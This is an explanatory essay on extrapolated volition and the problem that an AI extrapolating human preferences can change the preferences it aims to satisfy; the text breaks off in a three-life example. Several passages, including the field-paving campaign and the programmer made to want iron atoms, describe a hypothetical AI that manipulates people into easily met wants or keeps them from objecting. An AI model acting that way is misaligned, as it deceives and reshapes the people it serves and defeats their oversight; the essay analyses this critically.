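# Extrapolating human preferences when the extrapolation itself influences them

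## What extrapolated volition is, and how it can alter its own target

Extrapolated volition is a proposal for what a very capable AI should try to achieve. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and had better control over themselves, and would act on that rather than simply carry out their requests. The result for one person is a personal extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set out the best-known collective version, which covers all of humanity and is usually called CEV. Yudkowsky wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

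In both versions, the AI has to find out what people would want, but much of what it might do to find out, or to act on the answer, can change what they would want. It runs arguments on a model of the person and changes the world the person lives in, and the person may know this is happening. If the AI aims to satisfy whatever preferences exist at the end, it can succeed by changing them.

Extrapolated volition is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. "Values" is a vague word, and one prominent approach replaces it with "preferences". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this approach to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show in their actual choices, from ideal preferences, which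 they would have if they were rational and informed. Extrapolated volition aims at ideal preferences, and most of the difficulty lies in saying how to derive them from an actual person.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's starting example is a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The friend could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand over box B, burn box A, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it.

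Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A would be wrong: Fred would be disappointed; he would predictably regret his choice; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because he guessed wrong; and he would have picked B had he known where the diamond was. For an ordinary friend, these reasons all support the same action, but they can support different actions if the helper can change Fred as well as the boxes. A helper who could make Fred delighted with an empty box would prevent the disappointment and regret, but Fred would still have no diamond. Only the last two reasons are still based on what Fred wanted beforehand.

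Yudkowsky then gives a harder example, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of teaching, and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different versions of that education would probably lead to different AIs, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognise any of the future Freds who wrote them. In the box example, Fred lacks only one fact. Here, the result depends mostly on the extrapolation procedure, which somebody has to specify. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic": it takes knowledge of Fred's brain and of the world and returns an estimate of his volition. He points out that the name does not guarantee a sound estimate, since one could also give it to a process that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

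Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes three ways to extrapolate an individual. The first is to give them more knowledge, as with the boxes. The second is to have them consider more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is to make them more reflective, meaning better self-knowledge and, to some degree, better self-control. For example, a man campaigns against green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his emotions that showed a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, he would change his mind.

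These directions leave different amounts to the AI's discretion. Whether the diamond is in box B is a matter of fact, but the AI has much more choice about which arguments to put to someone and how long to go on. Self-control is probably the least settled direction since, as Yudkowsky concedes, someone has to decide which parts of a person get to control the others.

### The collective formula of 2004

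For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky wrote a formula that he described as poetic, and then glossed it clause by clause:

- "knew more": Fred asks for box A, and would ask for box B if he knew the facts.
- "thought faster": someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and after another week's thought would see and prefer a simpler way. The clause also covers thinking better.
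- "were more the people we wished we were": Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With the hatred reduced he would be horrified at the plan, so the plan is no part of his volition.
- "had grown up farther together": the extrapolation should include people's effects on one another. It should not produce the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.
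- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI acts on agreement among extrapolated people, with allowance for how strongly they hold their wishes.
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires count that the person would want to count.
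- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure may rewrite itself or put something else in its place.

Some readers have mistakenly taken the word "coherent" to mean that Yudkowsky expects everyone's extrapolated wishes to agree. In a remark that appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, he explains that the word restricts the AI to the parts of those wishes that do cohere.

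The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" matters most for influence because it includes people's wishes about their own wishes in the procedure. The AI determines whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it determines what his volition recommends. This looks circular, and Yudkowsky tried to avoid the circularity by having the AI work out what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then letting that version of Fred choose again. Asking what definition he would choose if he were wiser would already require a definition of wisdom.

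Yudkowsky declared the 2004 text obsolete within the text itself because he had confused two purposes of CEV. One was as a world to live in, and the other was as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure used only to work out what humanity would like to have instead. He kept the second and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He did not scrap it, and on Arbital he still describes CEV as the ideal target for a superintelligence, provided its builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal. He thinks it is a bad target for a first attempt because the mission is open-ended, the goal involves recursion, and even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and value-laden. He recommends that the first such AI do some limited task, and suggests CEV as something that everyone in a project might agree on for their second.

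More recent authors tend to distance themselves from CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and drops the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that what humanity would want is the only test of correctness, so the AI's builders must solve the entire extrapolation problem before they can check anything. It proposes instead minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes could not override. This objection is stronger when the AI can change what humanity would want, because the AI would then be changing the only test of correctness.

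### Two rules that look alike

A preference ranks one outcome above another, as when Fred prefers a diamond to an empty box. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change, such as Fred's hope of hating nobody. A reward function represents preferences formally by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. This representation is imperfect because some people prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and no assignment of numbers can match all three preferences. A policy says what the AI does in each situation, for instance "hand over the box with the diamond if you know which it is, and otherwise ask".

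Let s be the state of a person now, including their beliefs, desires and character. Let E(s) be the preferences that the extrapolation yields when it starts from s. Let a be an act of the AI, and s(a) the state in which that act leaves the person. There are then two ways to read the instruction "do what the person would want":

1. Choose the act whose outcome E(s) ranks highest.
2. Choose the act whose outcome E(s(a)) ranks highest.

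If no available act affects the person, s(a) equals s and the rules agree. Otherwise, they can give very different results. Suppose Ann owns a field that the AI can turn into a wood or a car park, and she would prefer the wood. The AI can also run a campaign on her that makes her love car parks so deeply that no further facts or reflection would restore her original preference.

| Act | Score under E(s) | Score under E(s(a)) |
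|---|---|---|
| Plant a wood | 6 | 6 |
| Pave the field | 1 | 1 |
| Run the campaign, then pave the field | 1 | 10 |

The AI plants the wood under E(s), but runs the campaign and paves the field under E(s(a)). The field ends up the same in the last two rows, so the whole gain from 1 to 10 comes from having a different version of Ann score it. Because the AI's act determines which version of Ann does the scoring, the AI will favor acts that make her easier to please.

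*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes this failure in an AI told to do what its programmer wants. If the programmer weakly wants X and gets 20 units of it, the AI scores 20. If the programmer strongly wants Y and gets 30 units, it scores 60. The AI scores nothing if it supplies one to a programmer who wants the other. When X is hard to get, the AI does best by making the programmer strongly want something plentiful and stable, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it.

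He did not think the design could be patched. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still gains by making him want something it can deliver with near certainty. If it may not modify him at all, it cannot talk to him, since talking would modify him. If the designers forbid particular methods, it has a motive to search for others. He explains the flaw by comparing a calculator that computes 2 + 3 with one that computes what it will itself display when someone enters 2 + 3, so that any number it displays is correct. An AI that follows E(s(a)) resembles the second.

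The programmer's wants in that essay are not extrapolated, and extrapolation does give some protection. Suppose the AI lies to Fred about the boxes. His decision changes, but the procedure supplies the diamond's true location, so E(s(a)) equals E(s). If the AI instead changes what Fred cares about, more facts may never undo the change. The danger in E(s(a)) therefore comes from changes that survive extrapolation, and a capable AI following that rule would have reason to look for them.

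Yudkowsky's moral theory uses E(s) as its standard. According to LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory, the word "right" refers, for a given person at a given moment, to the result of extrapolating that person's actual mind. On this view, a pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right. It would only make you want something other than what is right. E(s) can still rank an act highest because it changes the person, as when someone would, on reflection, want an education, but the standard for judging the change is set before the change happens.

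Fixing the standard raises the question of when to fix it. Readers of the 2008 essay asked whether a CEV-based AI should assess humanity once, at startup, or keep updating that assessment as people change. One of them could not find the answer in the 2004 paper.

### Three channels of influence

The AI can affect its target inside its model of the person, before it acts in the outside world. To extrapolate Fred's preferences, it has to present facts and arguments to a modelled Fred, and some inputs would change his mind without giving him any reason to change it. The extreme case on LessWrong's page is a rotating spiral pattern that in effect hacks a human brain. The page's remedy is to count only the kinds of argument that the person would endorse as valid, which again relies on meta-preferences. In the notation, s stays fixed and the problem is in E. Two procedures that are both described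 as adding "more arguments" can turn the same s into different preferences, depending among other things on the order of the arguments. Yudkowsky also warns on Arbital that real programmers who inspect a CEV computation might encounter something in the simulated future that hacks their minds.

The influence that s(a) describes comes through acts in the world. Yudkowsky noticed this problem in 2004. CEV predicts what people will come to value, but its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. He wrote that he was still thinking about how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion. Elsewhere in the paper, he says the rules should change now if people would predictably scream at them later. But whether people scream depends partly on what the AI does to them in the meantime, and an AI with the wrong rule could keep them from screaming instead of changing the rule. On Arbital,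 he also argues against using a prediction of people's views in a thousand years as the standard. The AI would affect those views, and if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally modified their own brains into a state of bliss.

The remaining channel is people's knowledge of the procedure. Someone who knows that an AI will extrapolate them, or is already doing so, has a reason to think about what the extrapolation will find. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he would enjoy knowing his own choices counted, but not in a way that would tempt him to manipulate his extrapolated vote. He also guessed that a CEV that argued with humanity or displayed its reasoning would do harm, because people might start asking their volitions for answers instead of working out their own philosophies. In this channel, s depends on E, and can do so before the AI acts.

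Extrapolated people can be strategic too. In one design on Arbital, the AI extrapolates everybody and then lets the extrapolated contributors to the project accept or reject the result. Extrapolated people who foresee this check might adjust their wishes to pass it, so the check would shape the outcome even if it never rejected anything. Yudkowsky proposes deleting this concern from any extrapolated person who has it. That may well work, but the AI would again be influencing the people in its model, this time by editing the people it was meant to consult.

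### Influence on preferences and say over preferences

Here, "influence" means the AI's effect on a person's preferences, and "say" means a person's power over which preferences the AI adopts. (The 2004 paper uses "influence" for what the AI does in the service of wishes that cohere.) A person can lack say without being influenced. For example, an AI might leave Fred's mind alone and adopt his neighbours' preferences about how he should live. Under E(s(a)), by contrast, Ann has complete say on paper because the AI adopts her preferences exactly, but the AI created those preferences.

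Yudkowsky describes a case that contains both. Suppose that 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish and 20% did not. The majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority, or it might vote to make sure that the minority grew up selfish too, and then let it keep its votes. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. He declined to rule it out in advance because programmers who fixed the result would be taking over the decision they had meant to leave to humanity.

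## How the route of an extrapolation shapes its result

The order in which an AI presents arguments to a modelled person can change what that person ends up wanting. Marcello, a contributor to LessWrong, raised this as an objection to the whole idea of extrapolating preferences. Someone's mood and the arguments they have already heard affect whether the next argument convinces them, and each argument that convinces them affects which later ones they trust. Two copies of one person that start in slightly different moods could therefore end up with very different values, even though each copy accepted only arguments that seemed good to it at the time.

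This complicates the proposal to count only the kinds of argument that a person would endorse as valid. If the route determines which arguments a person trusts, it also determines which arguments count.

In an article on CEV and moral philosophy, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author distinguish extrapolated agents, which CEV uses, from idealised ones. An idealised agent simply has certain perfections, such as logical omniscience, and nobody needs to say how the agent acquired them. An extrapolated agent is what the original person would be like after particular changes or experiences. Somebody therefore has to choose the changes and experiences, and CEV cannot skip the route by starting from a fully informed Fred.

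A commenter on Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) pointed out that no brain can hold all the knowledge in the universe, so an AI that makes someone "know more" must choose what to tell them and when. The commenter might care more about other people after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, but less after hearing a hundred about people treating each other badly.

### Two arguments in two orders

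Even in a simple invented example, the route can change the result. Suppose a person's view on some question is a number from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. Each argument supports some point on this scale. If that point is within 0.3 of the person's current view, they find the argument reasonable and move halfway to that point. Otherwise, they reject the argument and stay where they are. There are two arguments, one for 0.75 and one for 0.2.

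| Order | After the first argument | After the second | If both arguments keep coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, then 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | approaches 0.75 |
| 0.2, then 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 | approaches 0.2 |

In the first row the person moves to 0.625, and the argument for 0.2 is then 0.425 away, so they reject it. In the second row they move to 0.35, and the argument for 0.75 is then 0.4 away, so they reject that one. Both versions of the person heard the same arguments and judged them by the same rule, so whoever chooses the order determines the result.

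Thinking for longer widens the gap between the two versions here, from 0.275 towards 0.55, because each keeps accepting the argument it already likes and rejecting the other. The rule is crude, since real people sometimes come round to arguments they once dismissed. But the two versions still settle near 0.7 and 0.25 if the person moves a twentieth of the way towards each distant argument and the arguments keep alternating.

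With more arguments to choose from, the AI can move the person to almost any position. The person starts at 0.5, where they would reject an argument for 1. But if they hear arguments for 0.8, 0.95 and 1 in that order, they accept all three and finish at 0.9. Hearing arguments for 0.2, 0.05 and 0 in that order would move the same person to 0.1.

In a footnote, *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some subtler ways in which an advanced agent that learns its values by asking people questions could influence their answers. It could put certain questions to certain people, or ask them when they were particularly tired or alert. It could word its questions ambiguously, exploit a difference between its use of a term and theirs, or pick hypothetical cases that produce the answers it wants. Armstrong gives the example of the trolley problem, in which most people approve of pulling a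 lever to divert a runaway train away from five people and towards one, but far fewer approve of pushing someone in front of the train to save the same five. The agent could steer people towards either answer by choosing which version to present.

Armstrong describes conversations with real people, but the same methods work on a modelled person, where the AI controls much more. A modelled Fred must have some mood and some level of tiredness, so even an AI with no reason to steer him must choose both.

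### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper defines three quantities for dealing with unreliable extrapolations, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace. *Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable, intractable or random, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain indignantly if you did not. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need a long education before the result seemed obvious in retrospect, and at long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

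Distance, spread and muddle are all reasons for the AI to hold back. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Distance and spread should also weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage anyone to fill their life with them.

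These rules work best when an extrapolation goes wrong visibly. It is much less clear that they catch a steered route that ends in a confident result. In the numerical example, an AI that always presents the argument for 0.75 first will get 0.625 every time, and it will find no spread unless it also tries the other order. Yudkowsky attributes spread to variables that are quantum-random, unknown or too hard to compute, and an order that the AI picked is none of these. There is no muddle either, because the person who settles at 0.75 is quite sure of their view and may well be less conflicted than the person who started at 0.5.

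Checking the distance between the starting point and the result works a little better. The person at 0.5 would reject a bare argument for 1, which is a warning sign about any route that ends at 0.9. But if the AI explains the result by retracing the route argument by argument, the person will accept each step again. Distance also gives no warning about the shorter routes, because the AI can justify 0.625 to the person at 0.5 in one step and could have justified 0.35 just as easily.

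The obvious fix is to run the extrapolation along many routes and measure how much the results differ. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that "coherent" in CEV could apply to the different versions of a single extrapolated person, so that the AI acts only on what that person would want under almost any reasonable extrapolation. The reader was almost certain that an end to involuntary human death would pass this test, and less sure about animals. This seems a real improvement, since running both orders in the table would reveal much more uncertainty than running only one. But someone still has to list the reasonable routes, and they can leave some out. Isolating the person while they deliberate, which some proposals for limiting the AI's influence require, would not remove the problem, since someone would still have to decide what the person reads first.

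The restraints also might not apply at the stage where they matter most. After Yudkowsky decided that CEV should serve only as a first procedure, he reclassified the rules that tie the AI's actions to the degree of agreement, including the faster weakening of "do this", as optional features of a pleasant world to live in. The first procedure might still contain these rules, but only if they did not create so much inertia that humanity could no longer replace the procedure.

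### Advisers who have lived many lives

Some of what a person would need to know cannot be put in an argument. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that many of a person's values come from experience, and that people can extrapolate only so far about experiences they have not had. Before CEV existed, philosophers ran into the same difficulty in theories that define what is good for someone by what they would want with full information.

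The simplest version of such a theory fails on an example from crazy88, in which someone wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. Several philosophers therefore proposed that something is good for you if an ideal version of you would advise the actual you to pursue it. Railton (1986) identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they contemplated their present situation with full and vivid information and no errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls these Ideal Advisor theories.

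Sobel (1994) argued against them from two premises. The first is that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and the second is that experiencing one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. If the adviser lives all the candidate lives one after another, each life therefore affects how the adviser experiences the later ones. A person who has already lived as a celebrated musician will probably not experience a quiet life on a farm as a lifelong farmer would. The adviser's verdict then depends on the order of the lives, just as the verdict in the numerical example depends on the order of the arguments.

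Sobel therefore considered an amnesia model, which he took to be the most plausible way round this. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. This removes the effect of order while the adviser is living the lives, but Sobel found two problems with returning the memories. Suddenly recalling a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the adviser may be unable to judge the remembered lives. The adviser may also go mad. One could stipulate a sane adviser, but crazy88 and the co-author reply that anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them might be driven insane by the process, in which case no suitable adviser exists.

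Two more of Sobel's objections apply with or without amnesia. First, an ideal version of you extrapolated from today may disagree with one extrapolated from next year, and choosing either seems arbitrary. Second, an adviser who has experienced near-perfection might conclude that the actual you would be better off dead, much as a person with a severe brain injury might despair because they compare their life with the one they had before.

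The article argues that the problems with Ideal Advisor theories are somewhat less serious for CEV because its purpose is more modest. An Ideal Advisor theory is meant to define what is good for a person, so it has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal extrapolated volition is a technique for finding out what someone values, so it only has to be accurate enough. The article then sketches a version based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development, and appoints some of them to a parliament in which they vote and trade.

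Each member of this parliament lives only one life, so the amnesia problems disappear, and voting deals with the disagreement between versions. Members might still conclude that they would be better off dead, and none of them can compare their own life with all the others. Selecting the members is also difficult. The article notes that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, a randomly chosen parliament might be mostly insane. Choosing members deliberately gives the AI control over the result again. A roughly accurate method is good enough when its errors are random, because they should partly cancel over many members, but a biased choice of members produces errors that all point the same way.

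In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky described a way to add knowledge without any route. Someone reaches for a glass of bleach because they think it is water. The AI models how they make decisions, separates what they ultimately value from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The modelled person chooses water without having listened to anything. This works for the bleach, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would be enough in general. An accurate model of a human would be very messy, and replacing the beliefs would not turn what remains into consistent advice. Getting consistent advice still seems to require reflection, which happens in some order.

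### Mahatma Armstrong

Armstrong's 2013 post concerns what happens when people extrapolate themselves and at each stage become the person they wish they were. He saw no reason to trust humanity's extrapolated volition, or even his own, and thought that his own might go as follows:

1. The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and to value other humans more.
2. The second, now more altruistic, turns himself into a perfect utilitarian where humans are concerned, and starts to care more about animals.
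3. The third asks why humans should count for more than animals, and extends his altruism equally to every sentient creature.
4. The fourth is bothered that sentience has no clear definition and seems arbitrary. He extends his altruism to all living things.
5. The fifth observes that viruses blur the line between living and non-living. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
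6. The sixth suspects that there is art in everything, and makes himself value everything.
7. The seventh is in turmoil because animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides that he ought to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

The title alludes to a thought experiment that one of the commenters calls the Legend of Murder-Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he does not want anyone to die. But suppose he has a good reason to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by one percentage point. He would then mind murder slightly less when considering a second pill, and less again with each pill he took after that. The pills change Gandhi without giving him a reason to change, whereas each Armstrong has a reason for the next step. In both cases, the earlier steps have shaped the person who approves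 the next one.

Armstrong might trust the person he wishes to be to act rightly, but not to choose well whom to become next, especially after several levels. He gives the seventh Armstrong no credit for having descended from him, since he is fairly sure that torture could make him accept any values. He considers the objection that this case differs from torture because he would have followed the path willingly, and answers that now he knows where the path leads, he must change the path he would want to follow. He does not claim that such drift is inevitable. He wants his initial values to dominate when the conflict is large, which raises the question of whether the initial self should have a veto.

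Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a short dialogue. In it, he shows the sequence to the AI as an example of how CEV should not work, and the AI asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state a general rule that prohibits it. In another commenter's continuation, the human admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a small increase in intelligence. The AI then asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe.

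The commenters disagreed about where the error was. One picked the first step, because "more altruism" is something people feel they ought to say rather than a specific improvement. Another picked the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third thought the worst mistake was at step five, where "value all worthwhile things" amounts to "value all valuable things", and expected that an Armstrong who had become more intelligent along the way would notice it. Someone else objected to step four because a blurry boundary around sentience does not make all living things equally sentient. These are good objections to this particular chain, which is not very well reasoned. Armstrong replied that the chain only illustrates the general idea and that readers should substitute their own example of drift.

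Several readers thought he was wrong to judge the chain by where it ends. One pictured a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because rights for women would come next. Another imagined children who discover that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve the "problem of growing up". Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2004. Much about America in 2000 would horrify an American from 1800, and he thought something about a good future was guaranteed to horrify us. So neither a shocking result nor a person's approval at every step proves whether the route was good or bad.

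Yudkowsky's notion of distance would make the AI slower to act on the seventh Armstrong's wishes. Destroying all life is a drastic "do this" instruction, and the AI needs a great deal of certainty and agreement before it follows such an instruction from a remote self. But much of what the seventh Armstrong wants can also be stated as a prohibition, such as a ban on breaking rocks, and Yudkowsky gives remote selves a strong influence over what to prevent. He does require more agreement the more of the future a prohibition would rule out, so a ban on all predation would need more agreement than a ban on breaking one famous rock.

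Another suggestion from the comments was to allow only two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self. This would stop the story at the third or fourth Armstrong, but a single step is enough to separate 0.625 from 0.35, and it can be very large. Armstrong pursued this in *New circumstances, new values?*. Hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a person they disagree with, but most people object to brainwashing. No human can rewrite most people's goals that quickly, but an AI might be able to, and then the conversation would be brainwashing. People asked beforehand which kinds of step they approve of will probably approve of the conversation. A commenter disputed this, arguing that people consistently and strongly prefer not to have their agency reduced and would object to the conversation if they knew what it would do. That is probably true of most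 people, but somebody has to predict the effect and tell them, and in an extrapolation that is the AI's job.

### Endpoints that approve of themselves

An extrapolation also needs a rule for when to stop. Philosophers often use reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Armstrong argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that this rule is weak because you stop when you no longer have any urge to change your moral views or your views about how to revise them, so "the morality judges itself". The definition of the endpoint does not mention your initial values, so you can only hope that starting from them makes the outcome nice. If the result were a nasty coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), we would know only that it was coherent and left no desire to extrapolate further.

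The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a related worry about people who deny that there is an objective moral truth but still talk of inquiring into it. They may claim that moral truth is whatever their inquiry leads them to conclude. He suspects that this is not the normal kind of inquiry, because it sounds too unconstrained. A geologist's map can be wrong because the landscape doesn't depend on the map. If moral truth depends on the inquiry, a different route would lead to a different conclusion, and each conclusion would be correct by definition.

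Errors also tend to lead into stable endpoints. If an accident takes the process to a self-consistent state, it stays there, so noise is more likely to make it stop too early than to keep it going. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is complex, and it becomes much easier if at any point they drop one of them, which is then unlikely ever to come back. Or they might explore a possible future and become so enamoured of it that they overwrite any objections they had. The two endpoints in the numerical example, 0.75 and 0.2, are stable in the same way, because each keeps the other argument permanently out of range.

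Armstrong lists several broad ways to hold the endpoint closer to the start: reduce errors along the way, specify the right values beforehand, stay near the starting point, or work out what bad endpoints have in common and avoid those. For the last approach, he had elsewhere suggested requiring the final values to be about as complex as human values. This would rule out a person who has resolved every conflict by ceasing to care about anything, but not a complex set of values that the AI had steered someone into. It can also count against good changes. As a commenter observed, a person who applies one morality to people of one race and another to everyone else makes their views simpler when they drop the distinction, and many would call that an improvement.

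Some readers questioned whether there should be an endpoint at all. One argued that values adapt to the society people live in and will keep changing as long as that society does, so it might be better to ask what we want the process to look like than what the final state should be. This avoids an endpoint that approves of itself, but it makes the outcome depend even more on the route.

### How many endpoints there are, and whether it matters

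The danger depends partly on how many endpoints an extrapolation could reach, and from which starting points. In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested looking at the "attractor set", the states the process settles into. If there are few of them, the procedure determines the outcome more than a person's initial values do. Armstrong said that with ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors, moral realism would certainly be wrong and the process would clearly be flawed. One reader found nothing odd in this, since most optimisation problems have far fewer acceptable solutions than starting points. The reader has a point about the numbers, but in an ordinary optimisation problem something outside the search determines which solutions are acceptable.

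Yudkowsky anticipated in 2004 that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent endpoints. The AI could survey these endpoints to see whether one obviously stood out. If several were good enough, each optimal by its own criterion, he did not mind which was chosen ("okay. Whatever"), as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. He accepted that the programmers' choices might shape the whole human future, but noted that a bird chirping at their window might too.

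This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the result is arbitrary. If every endpoint is good, it hardly matters whether a bird or an AI picked among them. But the answer assumes we can recognise a nice place to live without relying on the approval of the people the process has produced. Their approval is not enough, because even the seventh Armstrong's frozen world is optimal by its own criterion. A bird is also no more likely to pick a bad endpoint than a good one, but an AI might be if some endpoints are easier for it to satisfy.

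Even if nearly all routes led to the same conclusion, this might prove little. The conclusion could be right, but human minds did not evolve to handle every possible moral argument, and the same weakness could mislead people whatever order they heard the arguments in.

In 2025, LessWrong users debated how widely extrapolated values would vary. One sceptic expected much disagreement to remain about where CEV would take a person, and was fairly confident that nobody currently has an effective way to resolve it. According to the sceptic, the standard defence is that alignment needs only a good enough solution, which shifts the dispute to what counts as good enough. The other side replied that the sceptic was rejecting what is valuable in the idea along with its flaws. They argued that the preferences in question are more than urges, because people endorse them and plan around them, and that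 a careful person could take precautions while reflecting. Nobody has extrapolated a person in the required sense, so both sides were arguing from intuition. The defence is most convincing for preferences that nearly every route would preserve, such as not wanting the solar system turned into paperclips, and least convincing for the open moral questions that people would most like an extrapolation to answer.

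Routes outside the model matter too. Armstrong has considered what it means to ask what a person would prefer if they were poor. The question could be about what they now think they would prefer, which may be wrong, or about what they would actually want once poor, which may depend on how they became poor. Medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a single dubious investment could each leave them with different preferences. If the AI can cause any of these, it can choose which preferences it will later have to satisfy.

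## Choices that create or defeat the preferences they are judged by

Suppose an AI is about to arrange either a quiet life (A) or a public career (B) for a woman named Ana. It has been told to do what Ana would want, but either life would change what she wants. The invented ratings below show how she would score both lives after living one of them. They assume that she knows the facts and has thought them over carefully, so further extrapolation would add nothing.

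| Case | Life Ana has led | Her rating of A | Her rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | A | 6 | 2 |
| Self-reinforcing | B | 1 | 9 |
| Self-frustrating | A | 3 | 7 |
| Self-frustrating | B | 7 | 3 |

In the self-reinforcing case, Ana will endorse whichever life the AI arranges, so the instruction has two correct answers. In the self-frustrating case, she will prefer whichever life she does not get, so the instruction has no correct answer. Better information about Ana would not help, because the AI already knows all the ratings, and the only thing left open, which later Ana will exist, depends on its own choice.

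An AI that follows E(s(a)) does get a result, because it scores each life by the ratings of the Ana who has lived it. In the self-reinforcing case, it compares 6 with 9 and picks the career. In the self-frustrating case, it compares 3 with 3 and finds a tie, although neither Ana would be content with the choice. The comparison also assumes that the two Anas use the scale the same way.

An AI that follows E(s) can ignore the table as long as Ana now has a firm preference between the two lives. But she may not have one. Or she may sincerely want whichever life she will be glad of afterwards, and then the AI needs the table again to follow E(s). How to choose among Ana's successive selves is a further question, and *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) discusses several existing solutions.

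### The marriage and the fiddler

These cases come from the philosophy of prudence, the study of what people should do for their own sake. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) imagines someone considering marriage who knows they would rather be single if married, and married if single. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) adds that marriage would give this person perfectionist ideas about marriage that their own would not live up to. He pairs this with a self-reinforcing case, in which a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they take up.

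Bykvist accepts that extrapolation can remove the conflict when a desire is conditional on its own persistence. An unmarried person who wants to be married only if they will still want it then might lose that desire on learning that they would not favour marriage once married. But ideals usually lack this condition. Someone who wants to be honest in the future wants it even for a future in which they have become dishonest and no longer care. Two fully informed versions of a person can therefore hold opposed ideals, and knowing about each other does not oblige either to give up their ideal.

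One could instead define ideal desires as those of a person who knows all the facts about value and cares only about what is objectively desirable. All versions of Ana would then agree. Bykvist objects that this makes the desires redundant, since the objective facts now determine what is good for her. Extrapolating Ana's desires would also be pointless, because the AI could use those facts directly if it had them.

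Even agreement between the two Anas may not settle what the AI should do. In one of Bykvist's examples, retold here with Ana's lives, she gives a life a positive number if she favours it, a negative number if she disfavours it, and zero if she is indifferent. After A, she gives A 0 and B −2. After B, she gives A 8 and B 6. She prefers A to B either way, which seems to make A better for her. But she would be indifferent to her life if she led A and would favour it if she led B, which seems to make B better. Bykvist shows that these two tests contradict each other, and he keeps the test based on how she would feel about each life if she led it.

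With three lives, agreement can even send the AI round in a circle. Suppose Ana could also become a teacher (C), and her rankings would be as follows:

- After A, she prefers C to A and A to B.
- After B, she prefers A to B and B to C.
- After C, she prefers B to C and C to A.

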